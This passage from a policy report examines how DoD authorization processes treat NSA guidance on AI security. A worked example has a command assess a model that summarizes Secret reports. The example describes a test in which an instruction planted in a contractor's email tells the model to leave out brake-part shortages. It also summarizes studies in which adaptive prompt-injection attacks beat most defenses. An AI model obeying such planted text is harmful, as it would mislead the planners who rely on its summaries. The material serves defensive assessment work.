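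NSA recommends using hashes and signatures to check that a model has not changed. DoD also asks for integrity checks (SI-7) when a team assesses a model, but SI-7 and its enhancements are missing from the deployment table. A package could therefore contain a hash from the day of the assessment and no plan to compute another. If an intruder swapped the model file in the fourth month, the evidence in the package would still show no problem. The depot can easily close this gap by having the server check the model's hash against the recorded one every time it loads the model.

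NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures for the original data and every revision. The guide lists general controls for cryptography (SC-13) and for proving who did what (AU-10), but doesn't mention quantum computers. The depot could satisfy the guide by signing its training records with RSA, or perhaps without signing them at all. Other documents may fill this gap. The 2025 edition of CNSS Policy 15 is meant to move national security systems toward quantum resistance, according to CSIAC. The DoW CIO's library also has a separate quantum-resistance strategy for DoD.

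An assessor could notice all three gaps and have no finding to record, because the depot would have met its controls.

The guide supports NSA's recommendation to monitor for drift more strongly than SP 800-53 does, since that catalog has no control requiring it. In the guide, DoD lists drift among the threats to models in use, calls monitoring a system's performance and continuing security "of utmost importance", and expects that system owners and the Chief Digital and AI Office will have to set thresholds. If someone challenged the depot's rule to stop predictions when the average error exceeds 15%, the owner could cite the guide. But the guide sets no performance standards, so the 15% figure would still be the depot's own choice.

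### What has changed since

Ten weeks after version 2, DoD announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The Department of War's release criticizes the "previous" framework for relying on static checklists and manual processes. The Construct has five phases:

- Design, in which engineers build security into the system's architecture
- Build, which ends when the system first becomes usable
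- Test, before the system reaches full capability
- Onboard, when automated monitoring starts
- Operations, with live dashboards and alerts

The ten tenets include automation, reusing assessments across systems, and tracking the most critical controls. The release does not mention AI or Assess Only, so it gives the depot no guidance on handling a model. The tenet on critical controls could still matter for AI systems. If DoD narrowed its attention to a short list of controls, whether SI-7 was on that list would affect those systems more than any of the 343 entries in Appendix B.

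Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) described the Construct as a replacement, as MeriTalk did, but later evidence suggests that the replacement is unfinished. In its sheet on the tenets, the DoD CIO promises better training for "RMF practitioners", which suggests that the framework is still in use. The DoW CIO's library had no entry for the Construct in July 2026, and no reissue of Instruction 8510.01 is publicly known.

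Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, described the change as still under way in 2026. She told a conference in Baltimore that DoD was "already moving out on overhauling" the Risk Management Framework and the ATO process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. She wanted continuous monitoring in place of "check-the-box compliance checklists". In August, *Outpaced*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, still treated the framework as governing the ATO and concluded that earlier reforms had fallen short of their intent.

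Other rules around the guide have changed faster. In 2025 DoD referred readers to test manuals that were not yet published, and in February 2026 it published one, Manual 5000.103, on cyber testing during development. In October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper to speed up the accreditation of vendors' software. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army plans to use frontier AI models for some of the security testing.

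The most important addition is an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since September 8, 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that software teams must now record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The record goes into the software's evidence package, as a bill of materials does. If a contractor used a coding model to write the program that connects the assistant to the repair manuals, the package should identify that model too. Developers remain accountable for code an AI wrote, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety.

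According to Harper, the instruction also directs DoD components to verify before deployment that each AI-enabled capability performs well enough, and to keep monitoring its performance in operation. An instruction has more authority than the tailoring guide, so this one could make the depot's drift check a duty rather than just good practice. It is less clear whether "AI-enabled capability" includes a finished model, such as the one that predicts brake wear, or only AI that helps to develop software. The owner should ask the Army's chief information officer before relying on either reading.

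An office that starts from DoD's public AI readiness pages could miss much of this. AI.mil's *Risk Management* has a short self-assessment, with questions such as who the authorizing official is and how the office ensures "appropriate adherence to cybersecurity guidance". Its list of resources includes Instruction 8510.01 and a brochure on ATOs for small businesses, but not the tailoring guide or either NSA sheet.

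## How authorizing officials and assessors treat the guidance

No publicly known document shows an authorizing official or control assessor treating either NSA sheet as a requirement. Officials ask for some of the practices the sheets recommend, such as testing a model before use and recording where its training data came from, but cite other sources for them. It is harder to tell whether they use the sheets as informal advice or ignore them.

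Authorization packages would show how officials and assessors treat the guidance, but they are rarely public. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), for example, describes the security and accreditation details of a chatbot the department runs as controlled information. Indirect evidence could come from memoranda from the services and their commands, handbooks for assessors, audits, officials' statements, and public accounts of authorized AI systems. An order to follow one of the guidance sheets would be strong evidence that officials use it, but a missing citation is much weaker evidence that they don't, since an official can act on a sheet without citing it.

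### Army memoranda

The Army's chief information officer had a good opportunity to adopt the 2024 sheet. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) appeared on June 27, ten weeks after the sheet. According to this memorandum, developers and system owners should document the source of their training data, track its versions and test their tools in a controlled environment. They should also get an authorizing official's approval before using government data to create or retrain a model.

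All of this overlaps with NSA's advice, but the sheet is not among the memorandum's fifteen references, which include NIST's AI risk framework and a GAO report on buying AI. An owner at the depot who relied on the memorandum would learn that the repair-manual assistant needs approval and testing, but would learn nothing about protecting its model weights.

The U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Modernization* memorandum of May 2, 2025, lists 58 controls and enhancements that the Army considers critical. Systems must still meet their other controls, but an assessor with little time will probably check these first. Nine of the twenty NSA recommendations compared earlier have a full match in SP 800-53. Only one of the nine, multifactor authentication for administrators, has its exact control on the Army's list. For two-person control, encrypted weights, logging and signed data, the list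 includes the basic control but not the enhancement that completes the match. It has nothing for the other four, which are hash checks, provenance, a developer's threat model and erasing drives.

The Army has been much stricter about controls in its financial systems than it appears to be about NSA's AI guidance. After auditors repeatedly found problems with critical controls, it issued *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (2025), which sets immediate consequences for systems that fail. No publicly known Army memorandum threatens an AI system's authorization because its owner ignored NSA's advice.

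The other services may differ from the Army. The Navy or Marine Corps may have adopted the sheets in their own documents, and a component may have written them into a handbook for its assessors. Such a handbook would be the best evidence short of an authorization package, because it would show what assessors ask for.

### Audits

No publicly known DoD audit has treated an NSA sheet as a standard by faulting a system for departing from it. Auditors seem to start from an organization's existing requirements. In May 2026 MeriTalk reported that DoD's inspector general had found several required controls missing from the connections between Advana, a department-wide data platform, and the 437 systems that feed it. For a civilian comparison, auditors at the Department of Agriculture found that 73 of 82 AI uses had no authorization, according to ExecutiveGov. Those auditors measured Agriculture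 against OMB's requirements.

Before NSA founded the AI Security Center, the DoD inspector general's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) examined whether components had applied security controls to protect their AI data and technology. A similar audit today could show whether anyone uses the center's guidance sheets.

*Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines the broader subject of how DoD carries out its policy on the responsible use of AI. As of February 2026, DoD had counted 378 uses of AI across the department, but public accounts of authorization cover only a few of them.

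### AI systems that officials have authorized

The Air Force's account of NIPRGPT is unusually detailed. NIPRGPT's authorization rests on CNSSI 1253, SP 800-53 and an Air Force instruction. Independent assessors also checked the system against DISA's STIGs, DISA's guides for cloud services and software containers, and DoD's designs for zero-trust networks. The Air Force names neither NSA sheet but mentions unspecified "supplementary documentation", which could include them. It gives no date for the authorization, so the decision may predate the 2025 sheet.

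Some of the safeguards resemble NSA's advice anyway. Users log in with multifactor authentication, the system records their interactions, and a certified DoD red team attacked both the infrastructure and the language models. The team might have been following NSA's 2024 sheet, or it might have done the same tests without it.

Less is public about GenAI.mil, DoD's portal for commercial AI tools, which added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that both had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorization for environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT keeps its data inside that environment and does not use it for training. ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its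 own ChatGPT today* (2026).

Military Times (2026) cited a former defense official who said that preparing models for the portal requires security testing involving DISA and NSA. This is the best public sign that NSA plays a practical part in authorizing AI systems. But it comes from one unnamed person, and it is not publicly known what the tests cover or whether the AI Security Center takes part. NSA's testers might use the center's sheets, classified methods, or DoD's ordinary requirements.

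### The overlay of 2024

Officials have said little publicly about how they use the sheets. NSA used the language of advice when it released the first one, describing it as "intended to support" system owners.

David McKeown came closest to explaining DoD's approach when he described its less "prescriptive" AI overlay in 2024. He told Federal News Network that the overlay was "a start", but he thought AI also needed a broader framework like NIST's because many of its risks have nothing to do with cybersecurity. He also wanted the department to keep checking that an algorithm "stays within tolerance" after testing.

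The overlay probably became the tailoring guide. In that guide, the Department of Defense kept this flexible approach and left out the NSA sheets. Security leaders who wanted flexibility in their own AI guidance would have had little reason to make NSA's guidance mandatory.

DoD can make an AI security practice binding on its components by putting it in an instruction, as it did for software development in September 2026. Harper reports that the instruction requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it for security flaws before using it. It also bars them from entering non-public DoD code into AI tools that the department neither hosts nor has approved.

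### How authorization works in practice

*Outpaced*, published by CSET in August 2026, is the fullest recent account of the authorization process. Katherine Carroll, the Space Force major who wrote it, searched public and internal government repositories for data on how long authorizations take and found no benchmarks. She relied instead on government documents, research, news reports and the experience of officials, program managers and contractors. She also followed an imaginary program, a commercial drone swarm that uses AI, through every step. This method can show where programs get stuck, but not how often or how long each obstacle delays them.

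Much of the delay comes before anyone tests a security control. A program has to find an authorizing official with the right authority and time available, and DoD has no central directory of these officials. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year. Carroll also cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, the longest of which took 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to a portal.

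Authorizing officials also differ in what they require. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of them, and their procedures and paperwork vary. Some demand every applicable control before they sign. Others accept a small set of critical controls, but programs often can't find out in advance which ones. Assessments range from a telephone call to a physical audit. One official might therefore require two-person control of the depot's model weights, while another reviewing the same package would not. This gives programs an incentive to seek out less demanding officials.

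Under DoD's reciprocity policy, one official can reuse another's assessment. But the official who could reuse it may not know it exists, may struggle to get access to it, or may want different controls, so program offices often give up on reuse and start again.

The services have also reached different decisions about language models. In July 2025, the Air Force cleared its NIPRGPT account for release. That same month, Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) reported that the Army had banned early government language models because they lacked features of its own newer system. Leonel Garciga, the Army chief information officer who explained the ban, had signed the 2024 memorandum that discouraged Army commands from banning such tools.

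Carroll never mentions the NSA sheets, even though her example is an AI system. She warns that judging a model's training data takes very different skills from completing an authorization package. In her example, the assessor knows nothing about AI and asks for documents that are meaningless for such a model or impossible to produce. Such an assessor might well find the sheets useful as a source of questions, whatever their legal status.

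### Why the same sheet can carry different weight

No authorizing official has publicly explained how he or she uses the sheets, but the pressures on these officials suggest some likely answers.

According to the U.S. Army's *Updated Amplifying Guidance for Army Authorizing Officials* (2025), an Army authorizing official is a general, a senior civilian executive or someone of equivalent rank. If a thief copied the depot's model weights, investigators would ask the official why a single administrator had access to them. An official who expects that question may treat any NSA document as a standard of care, the level of caution that others in the job would consider reasonable. Carroll points out that authorizing officials answer for breaches but have not had to answer for delays, and that the program's budget pays for whatever they demand. It is therefore usually safer for an official to ask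 for one more safeguard.

An official under pressure to field a system quickly has reason to treat the sheets as optional. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described Memorandum 11 as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. When ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, an official told Vincent that DoD was moving "at wartime speed". Section 1521 of the 2026 defense authorization act also makes delay harder to defend by requiring deadlines for authorizations, a way to appeal when they stall and written reasons for delays. An official who has to justify a delay in writing will find an NSA recommendation a weaker reason than a DoD requirement.

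Some authorizing officials also need the systems they authorize. In July 2025, the U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025) delegated part of the authorizing role to corps commanders so that operations could continue. A commander whose trucks are waiting for parts will feel the effects of a delay immediately, while the theft of a model may never happen. Neither this memorandum nor the one on authorizing officials lists an AI document among its references.

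A control assessor has less freedom than the authorizing official. If the depot has met every requirement, the assessor can only describe the risk and recommend a fix, even if they think highly of the NSA's 2024 information sheet.

Such a recommendation can still have consequences in the Army. If the system's owner departs from what the assessor at the Army's network command recommended, the official responsible for the Army's whole network makes the final decision on connecting the system to it. In May 2025, the Army also decided to assess each system once instead of several times, so one assessor's opinion of the sheets may now matter more.

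### Should the advice be mandatory?

There is no known public debate about making these two sheets mandatory, but people have argued for years about how much the authorization process should require, and many of their arguments apply to the sheets.

Mandatory rules could give every system the same minimum protection. Congress favored a common approach when it ordered a department-wide policy on AI security, which AGORA summarizes as a standard policy. Carroll wants officials to publish the controls they consider critical, because programs now have to guess which ones those are. DoD would also have to specify the tests, because if it only ordered everyone to "thoroughly test" modified models, one depot might try five questions and another five thousand, and both could claim to have complied.

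A common standard would also make it easier for one official to rely on another's decision. Congress told DoD in the 2025 defense authorization act to develop a policy requiring officials to accept security analysis that another component had already approved. Carroll would go further and let a system that meets shared critical controls operate across the services with one valid authorization. The main counterargument is in DoD's guidance on reciprocity, where the department asks officials to consider each system carefully. A language model that answers questions about repair manuals may become dangerous in a unit that lets it order parts. Carroll accepts part of this objection and would exclude systems such as nuclear command and control.

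Buyers might also gain leverage over suppliers. Carroll cites a 2021 GAO review in which three of five weapons programs had awarded contracts with only vague cybersecurity terms, such as "comply with the RMF". Contractors told GAO that they could not work out from such phrases what the government wanted. If DoD required a threat model for every AI system it bought, a vendor could not easily refuse to give the depot one.

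However, DoD can get much of this through individual contract terms. According to Harper, DoD's software instruction already calls for contractual guarantees that vendors of approved AI tools will not use government data to train public models. A mandate also gives the depot no leverage over the developer of a free open-weight model. Carroll warns that administrative barriers discourage new commercial suppliers.

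One objection to a mandate is that AI guidance goes out of date quickly. Katie Arrington, then DoD's acting chief information officer, complained in 2025 that an authorization captures "a snapshot in time" while the software keeps changing. The 2024 sheet has the same weakness, since it barely mentions prompt injection and does not cover agents. If DoD had made it mandatory in 2024, owners might now be working on its requirements while neglecting newer threats. But some of its advice, such as two-person control and hash checks, should remain useful for newer models, and DoD could set a date for reviewing the rest.

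Another objection is that one set of rules cannot fit every system. McKeown's looser overlay reflects this concern, and NIST expects organizations to tailor its controls instead of applying the whole catalog. A depot that runs a public open-weight model, for instance, gains little by keeping the weights secret. Supporters of a mandate could point to STIGs, which are compulsory but allow documented exceptions. But exceptions take up the time of authorizing officials, who may already be responsible for hundreds of systems.

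Carroll's main worry about long lists of controls is box-ticking, which she calls "compliance theater". An assessor who doesn't understand a model can still confirm that every document is in the package. Making the sheets optional does not solve this, because the assessor still wouldn't understand the model. Carroll wants programs to meet a short list of critical controls and then face continuous attacks by automated AI red teams. She acknowledges that people may trust the results too readily. The attacks could also miss a backdoor.

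The last objection is that authorization causes delay. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that DoD now treats barriers such as authorizations as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A year earlier, the Defense Innovation Board, a DoD advisory body, had proposed dropping compliance requirements before authorization and making vendors pay if something went wrong. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software problems whose fixes were waiting for authorization.

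Carroll still rejects the board's proposal, because a financial penalty cannot undo the loss of sensitive data. Her findings also suggest that a new requirement need not slow a program down. If programs lose months finding out what an official wants, a short published list of mandatory AI practices, each with a test, could save time. Making every sentence of both sheets mandatory would probably slow programs down.

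## A worked example: assessing a purchased language model against the guidance

The case in this section is invented. An Army logistics command receives about 300 Secret readiness reports a week and wants a language model to summarize them for its planners. It buys a license and a year of support for an open-weight model from an outside developer. It then trains the model further on 3,000 old reports and runs it on its own servers on a Secret network. The model has no tools, so it can only read a report and return a summary. Some reports quote emails from foreign repair contractors.

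The 2024 sheet applies here because the command itself deploys a model that somebody else developed. Neither sheet binds the command, but the system's owner wrote three of NSA's recommendations into the security plan, which the authorizing official approved. The assessor therefore tests these three recommendations like any other requirement and adds the results to the server's authorization package, as the Assess Only process requires.

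### Two-person control of the weights

Anyone can download the original weights, but the command treats its own version as Secret because it learned from Secret reports. The plan includes this statement, under AC-3(2) and CM-5(4):

"No person acting alone can open, copy, export or replace the summarizer's weights, including from a backup."

The assessor first reads the access settings, the list of administrators and a month of logs. The assessor then spends an afternoon with the administrators, trying to break the rule:

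| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| One administrator tries to open, copy, export and replace the weights | The system refuses all four |
| The same administrator tries to restore last night's backup to another server | Refused |
| The administrator requests access, then tries to approve the request from a second account | Refused, because both accounts belong to one person |
| The administrator tries to log in as the program that loads the model | Refused |
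| The person who runs the virtual machines copies the server's whole disk | The copy works, but the weights on it are encrypted and the key is in a hardware security module |
| Two administrators open the weights together | The system allows it and logs both names |
| One administrator proposes a file with a single altered byte | The second compares the hashes and rejects it |

The attempt by two administrators has to succeed, because a broken system that refused everyone would pass most of the other tests. The altered file tests two-person integrity.

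The assessor finds that the command meets the requirement and records the date, the accounts used, the log entries and the hash of the weights file in the security assessment report. The POA&M needs no entry. Two administrators working together could still steal the weights, and the assessor can mention this as a remaining risk.

### A certificate the developer will not give

The second statement in the plan reads, "The developer has certified that the model's training data contained no known compromised data." In the 2025 sheet, NSA advises buyers to strongly consider requiring such a certificate. The owner asked for one only after signing the contract. The developer refused to certify data collected from the web and sent a two-page summary of its sources instead.

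The assessor finds that the command does not meet the requirement and records the request, the refusal and what remains unknown. NSA also recommends tracking the training data of any earlier models a model was built from. The developer discloses in its summary that it started from another company's model but gives no information about that model's data, so the assessor lists that data among the unknowns.

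The owner could have avoided this finding by promising only to request a certificate and report the answer, though the risk would have been the same. The command now has three choices.

**Using another model** is the only way to meet the statement as written. A developer willing to sign the certificate may also be more willing to answer questions after an incident. But the certificate would cover only compromises the developer knows about, and the new model might write worse summaries or be easier to manipulate. The command would also have to repeat its training and testing. This option would have been much more attractive before the command signed the contract.

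The command can add compensating measures to limit the harm from a bad summary. The application can show the source paragraph from the report next to each sentence of the summary. The command can require planners to read the original report before acting on a reported shortage, and an analyst can check 20 summaries a week against the full reports, especially for omissions. These measures help even against a backdoor that the developer never noticed. They also take time, and the command doesn't need the model if checking a summary takes as long as reading the report.

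**Accepting the risk with a POA&M entry** lets the planners start work now and puts the decision on record. NSA's 2024 sheet supports this approach, advising organizations to make sure that the risks are "understood and accepted" where part of the supply chain cannot meet their standards.

A POA&M entry is poorly suited to a risk that may never go away. DoD's tailoring guide requires offices to track and close unmitigated risks that result from tailoring, but the command can't close an entry whose only milestone is a certificate that the developer has refused to give. The Defense Acquisition University's page *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework* describes the POA&M as a plan for fixing *unacceptable* risks, so it is an odd place for one the official has accepted. The acceptance therefore belongs in the authorization decision document, and the POA&M entry needs milestones that the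 command can reach by itself.

The command combines the second and third choices. Its POA&M entry reads:

- **Weakness:** The developer refused on October 14, 2026, to certify the model's training data.
- **Measures in place:** Source paragraphs beside each sentence, mandatory reading of the original before acting on a shortage, and a weekly check of 20 summaries.
- **First milestone:** By March 1, 2027, test two models whose developers will certify their data.
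- **Second milestone:** By June 1, 2027, replace the model or ask the authorizing official to renew the acceptance.
- **Responsible:** The system owner.

This seems the best choice for a model that only writes summaries for people who can check them. If the model ordered parts by itself, the case for replacing it would be much stronger.

### Five hundred attacks, none successful

For the third recommendation, input validation, the owner wrote a testable statement under SI-10: "The system checks every report before the model reads it, and none of 500 planted instructions changes a summary."

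The checking program removes hidden text and marks quoted emails as information rather than instructions. To test it, the assessor plants an instruction in each of 500 reports. One, in a contractor's email, is to leave out any shortage of brake parts. The model follows none of the planted instructions, so the command meets the requirement.

The result does not show that the success rate is zero. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 500 fail is (1 − p)^500. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%:

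(1 − p)^500 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

If the true rate were higher than 0.6%, a test of this size would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same upper limit.

The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 0.6%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is

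1 − (1 − 0.006)^200 ≈ 0.70, or 70%

To show with the same confidence that this chance is no more than 5%, the assessor would need about 11,700 attempts without a success.

The 500 attempts may also not be independent. Suppose the assessor wrote 50 instructions and planted each in ten reports. If an instruction that fails in one report nearly always fails in the others, the test gives little more information than 50 independent attempts would, and the upper bound rises to about 6%.

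### Attackers who adapt

The main problem is that the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and more attempts of the same kind would not fix this. A real attacker can see which attacks fail and modify them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The paper used automated adaptive attacks, which are revised repeatedly according to how the system responds, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Against two defenses that change the model's instructions, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2%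 with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) is closer to the command's test because it gives results for a limited number of attempts. It tests seven web-browsing AI agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts per task and revise the injection each time, the attacks succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41% of the tasks.

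These results also show how badly the formula for repeated attempts can mislead. The third column below applies it to each model's rate for fixed attacks:

| Model | Fixed attacks | Formula's prediction for 64 attempts | Up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |

The prediction is much too low for GPT-5.5 and much too high for Sonnet 5. The fixed test also ranks these two models in the wrong order, so a command that used it to choose between them would have picked the one that adaptive attackers beat twice as often.

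Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were also worse at resisting attacks that sought a false answer than attacks that sought a change, such as altering a setting. Sonnet 5 gave the attacker's chosen answer in 40.57% of the relevant tasks but made a change the attacker wanted in only 7.90%. The summarizer can't change anything, which limits the damage, but an attacker who wants to hide a shortage of brake parts needs only a false answer.

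Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents share notes while they looked for an injection that worked. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model use a tool unrelated to its task, such as one that records blood pressure when the task was to book a tutor. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of the scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts, and in 66% when they had 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in only 1% to 5% of the scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts.

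The attackers in these studies could see how their targets responded. A foreign contractor who emails a depot cannot see the summaries on a Secret network, but can download the original version of the command's open-weight model, practice on it thousands of times and send only the email that worked best. That email may fail against the command's version, which has had further training and sits behind the checking program. Still, the command would learn almost nothing about how many attempts the attacker had made by counting suspicious emails on its own network.

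Safeguards outside the model look more promising. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model under nine defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The command should not expect equally good results, because code can search for a known secret much more easily than it can detect that a summary has left out a shortage.

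*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that a defense outside the model remained effective against an adaptive attack, which succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard one. The paper cautions that the adaptive attack may simply have been weak.

The assessor should therefore report the result without calling the system "resistant to prompt injection". An accurate entry would be: "None of 500 fixed attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.6%. We did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses."

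### What the authorizing official could sign

The package now has two requirements that the command meets and one that it does not. It also has a serious gap in the evidence on prompt injection. According to DoD, a system without adequate evidence for an authorization must have its deficiencies listed in the POA&M and can receive only an ATO with conditions. The official could sign this:

> I authorize the report summarizer to operate on the Secret network until December 1, 2027, using only the model version identified by hash in the assessment report. I accept the risks that its training data was compromised and that planted text could distort a summary, because the model cannot act on other systems and planners must read the original report before acting on a shortage. As a condition, a red team must test the system with adaptive attacks by March 31, 2027, and report the results to me.

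The statement names the risks, explains why the official accepts them and sets a condition with a date. The official has a personal reason to word it carefully, because DoD requires authorizing officials' annual performance evaluations to cover how well they manage and reduce cybersecurity risk.

The red team should have its own copy of the model and the checking program, and enough time to revise its attacks. It should include people as well as automated tools. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while human testers as a group succeeded in all of them.

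### If the recommendations were mandatory

If CNSS issued a directive that made all three recommendations mandatory for national security systems, including the summarizer, the Army would have to comply under the White House memorandum of June 12, 2026. Nothing in the memorandum allows an authorizing official to waive a CNSS directive.

The finding on two-person control would stay the same, except that the assessor would also cite the directive. The effect on input validation would depend on the directive's wording. An order to "implement input validation" might require nothing new from the command. Probably nobody could comply with an order to "prevent prompt injection" using today's models.

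The missing certificate would change the decision. The official could no longer accept its absence, however good the compensating measures were. The command would have to find another model or get an exception from CNSS, if the directive allowed for one. Until then, the official could sign only something like this:

> I do not authorize the report summarizer to operate, because its developer has not certified the training data as the CNSS directive requires and CNSS has not granted an exception. The command may test the system until June 1, 2027, but planners may not use its summaries.

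Even the permission to test is valid only if the directive does not cover systems under test. A POA&M entry would still help track the search for another model, but it would not exempt the command from the directive.

### Common errors in packages

It is not publicly known how often packages contain the following errors, but the wording of the guidance makes all three easy to commit.

If the command's plan stated only that the summarizer "follows NSA guidance on AI security", the assessor would not know what to test. The plan should list each practice the command adopted, with its control and test, as well as the practices it decided against and why.

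An authorization package can wrongly claim compliance with guidance that does not cover the system. Suppose the command also gives its planners accounts on a vendor-run chatbot and copies the summarizer's paragraph about the 2024 sheet into the chatbot's package. The sheet does not cover the chatbot, and the command cannot put the vendor's weights under two-person control. The same error can develop over time. If the command later lets the summarizer send email or order parts, the summarizer becomes an agent, and its package also needs to address the 2026 guidance on agents.

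When a command updates a model it has already assessed, the earlier test results don't necessarily apply to the new version. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3% of the scenarios and its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in 31%, within 150 attempts. The update was an improvement, but a command that had results for only one version and assumed they applied to the other would have been badly wrong.

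Smaller changes also require testing. In the 2025 sheet, NSA considers verification and validation necessary each time new data or user feedback goes into a model. If the command retrains the summarizer on its planners' corrections, it should test each new version against the attacks that worked for the red team. The authorization in this example covers only the version with the recorded hash, so an administrator who installs an update without approval puts an unauthorized model on a Secret network.
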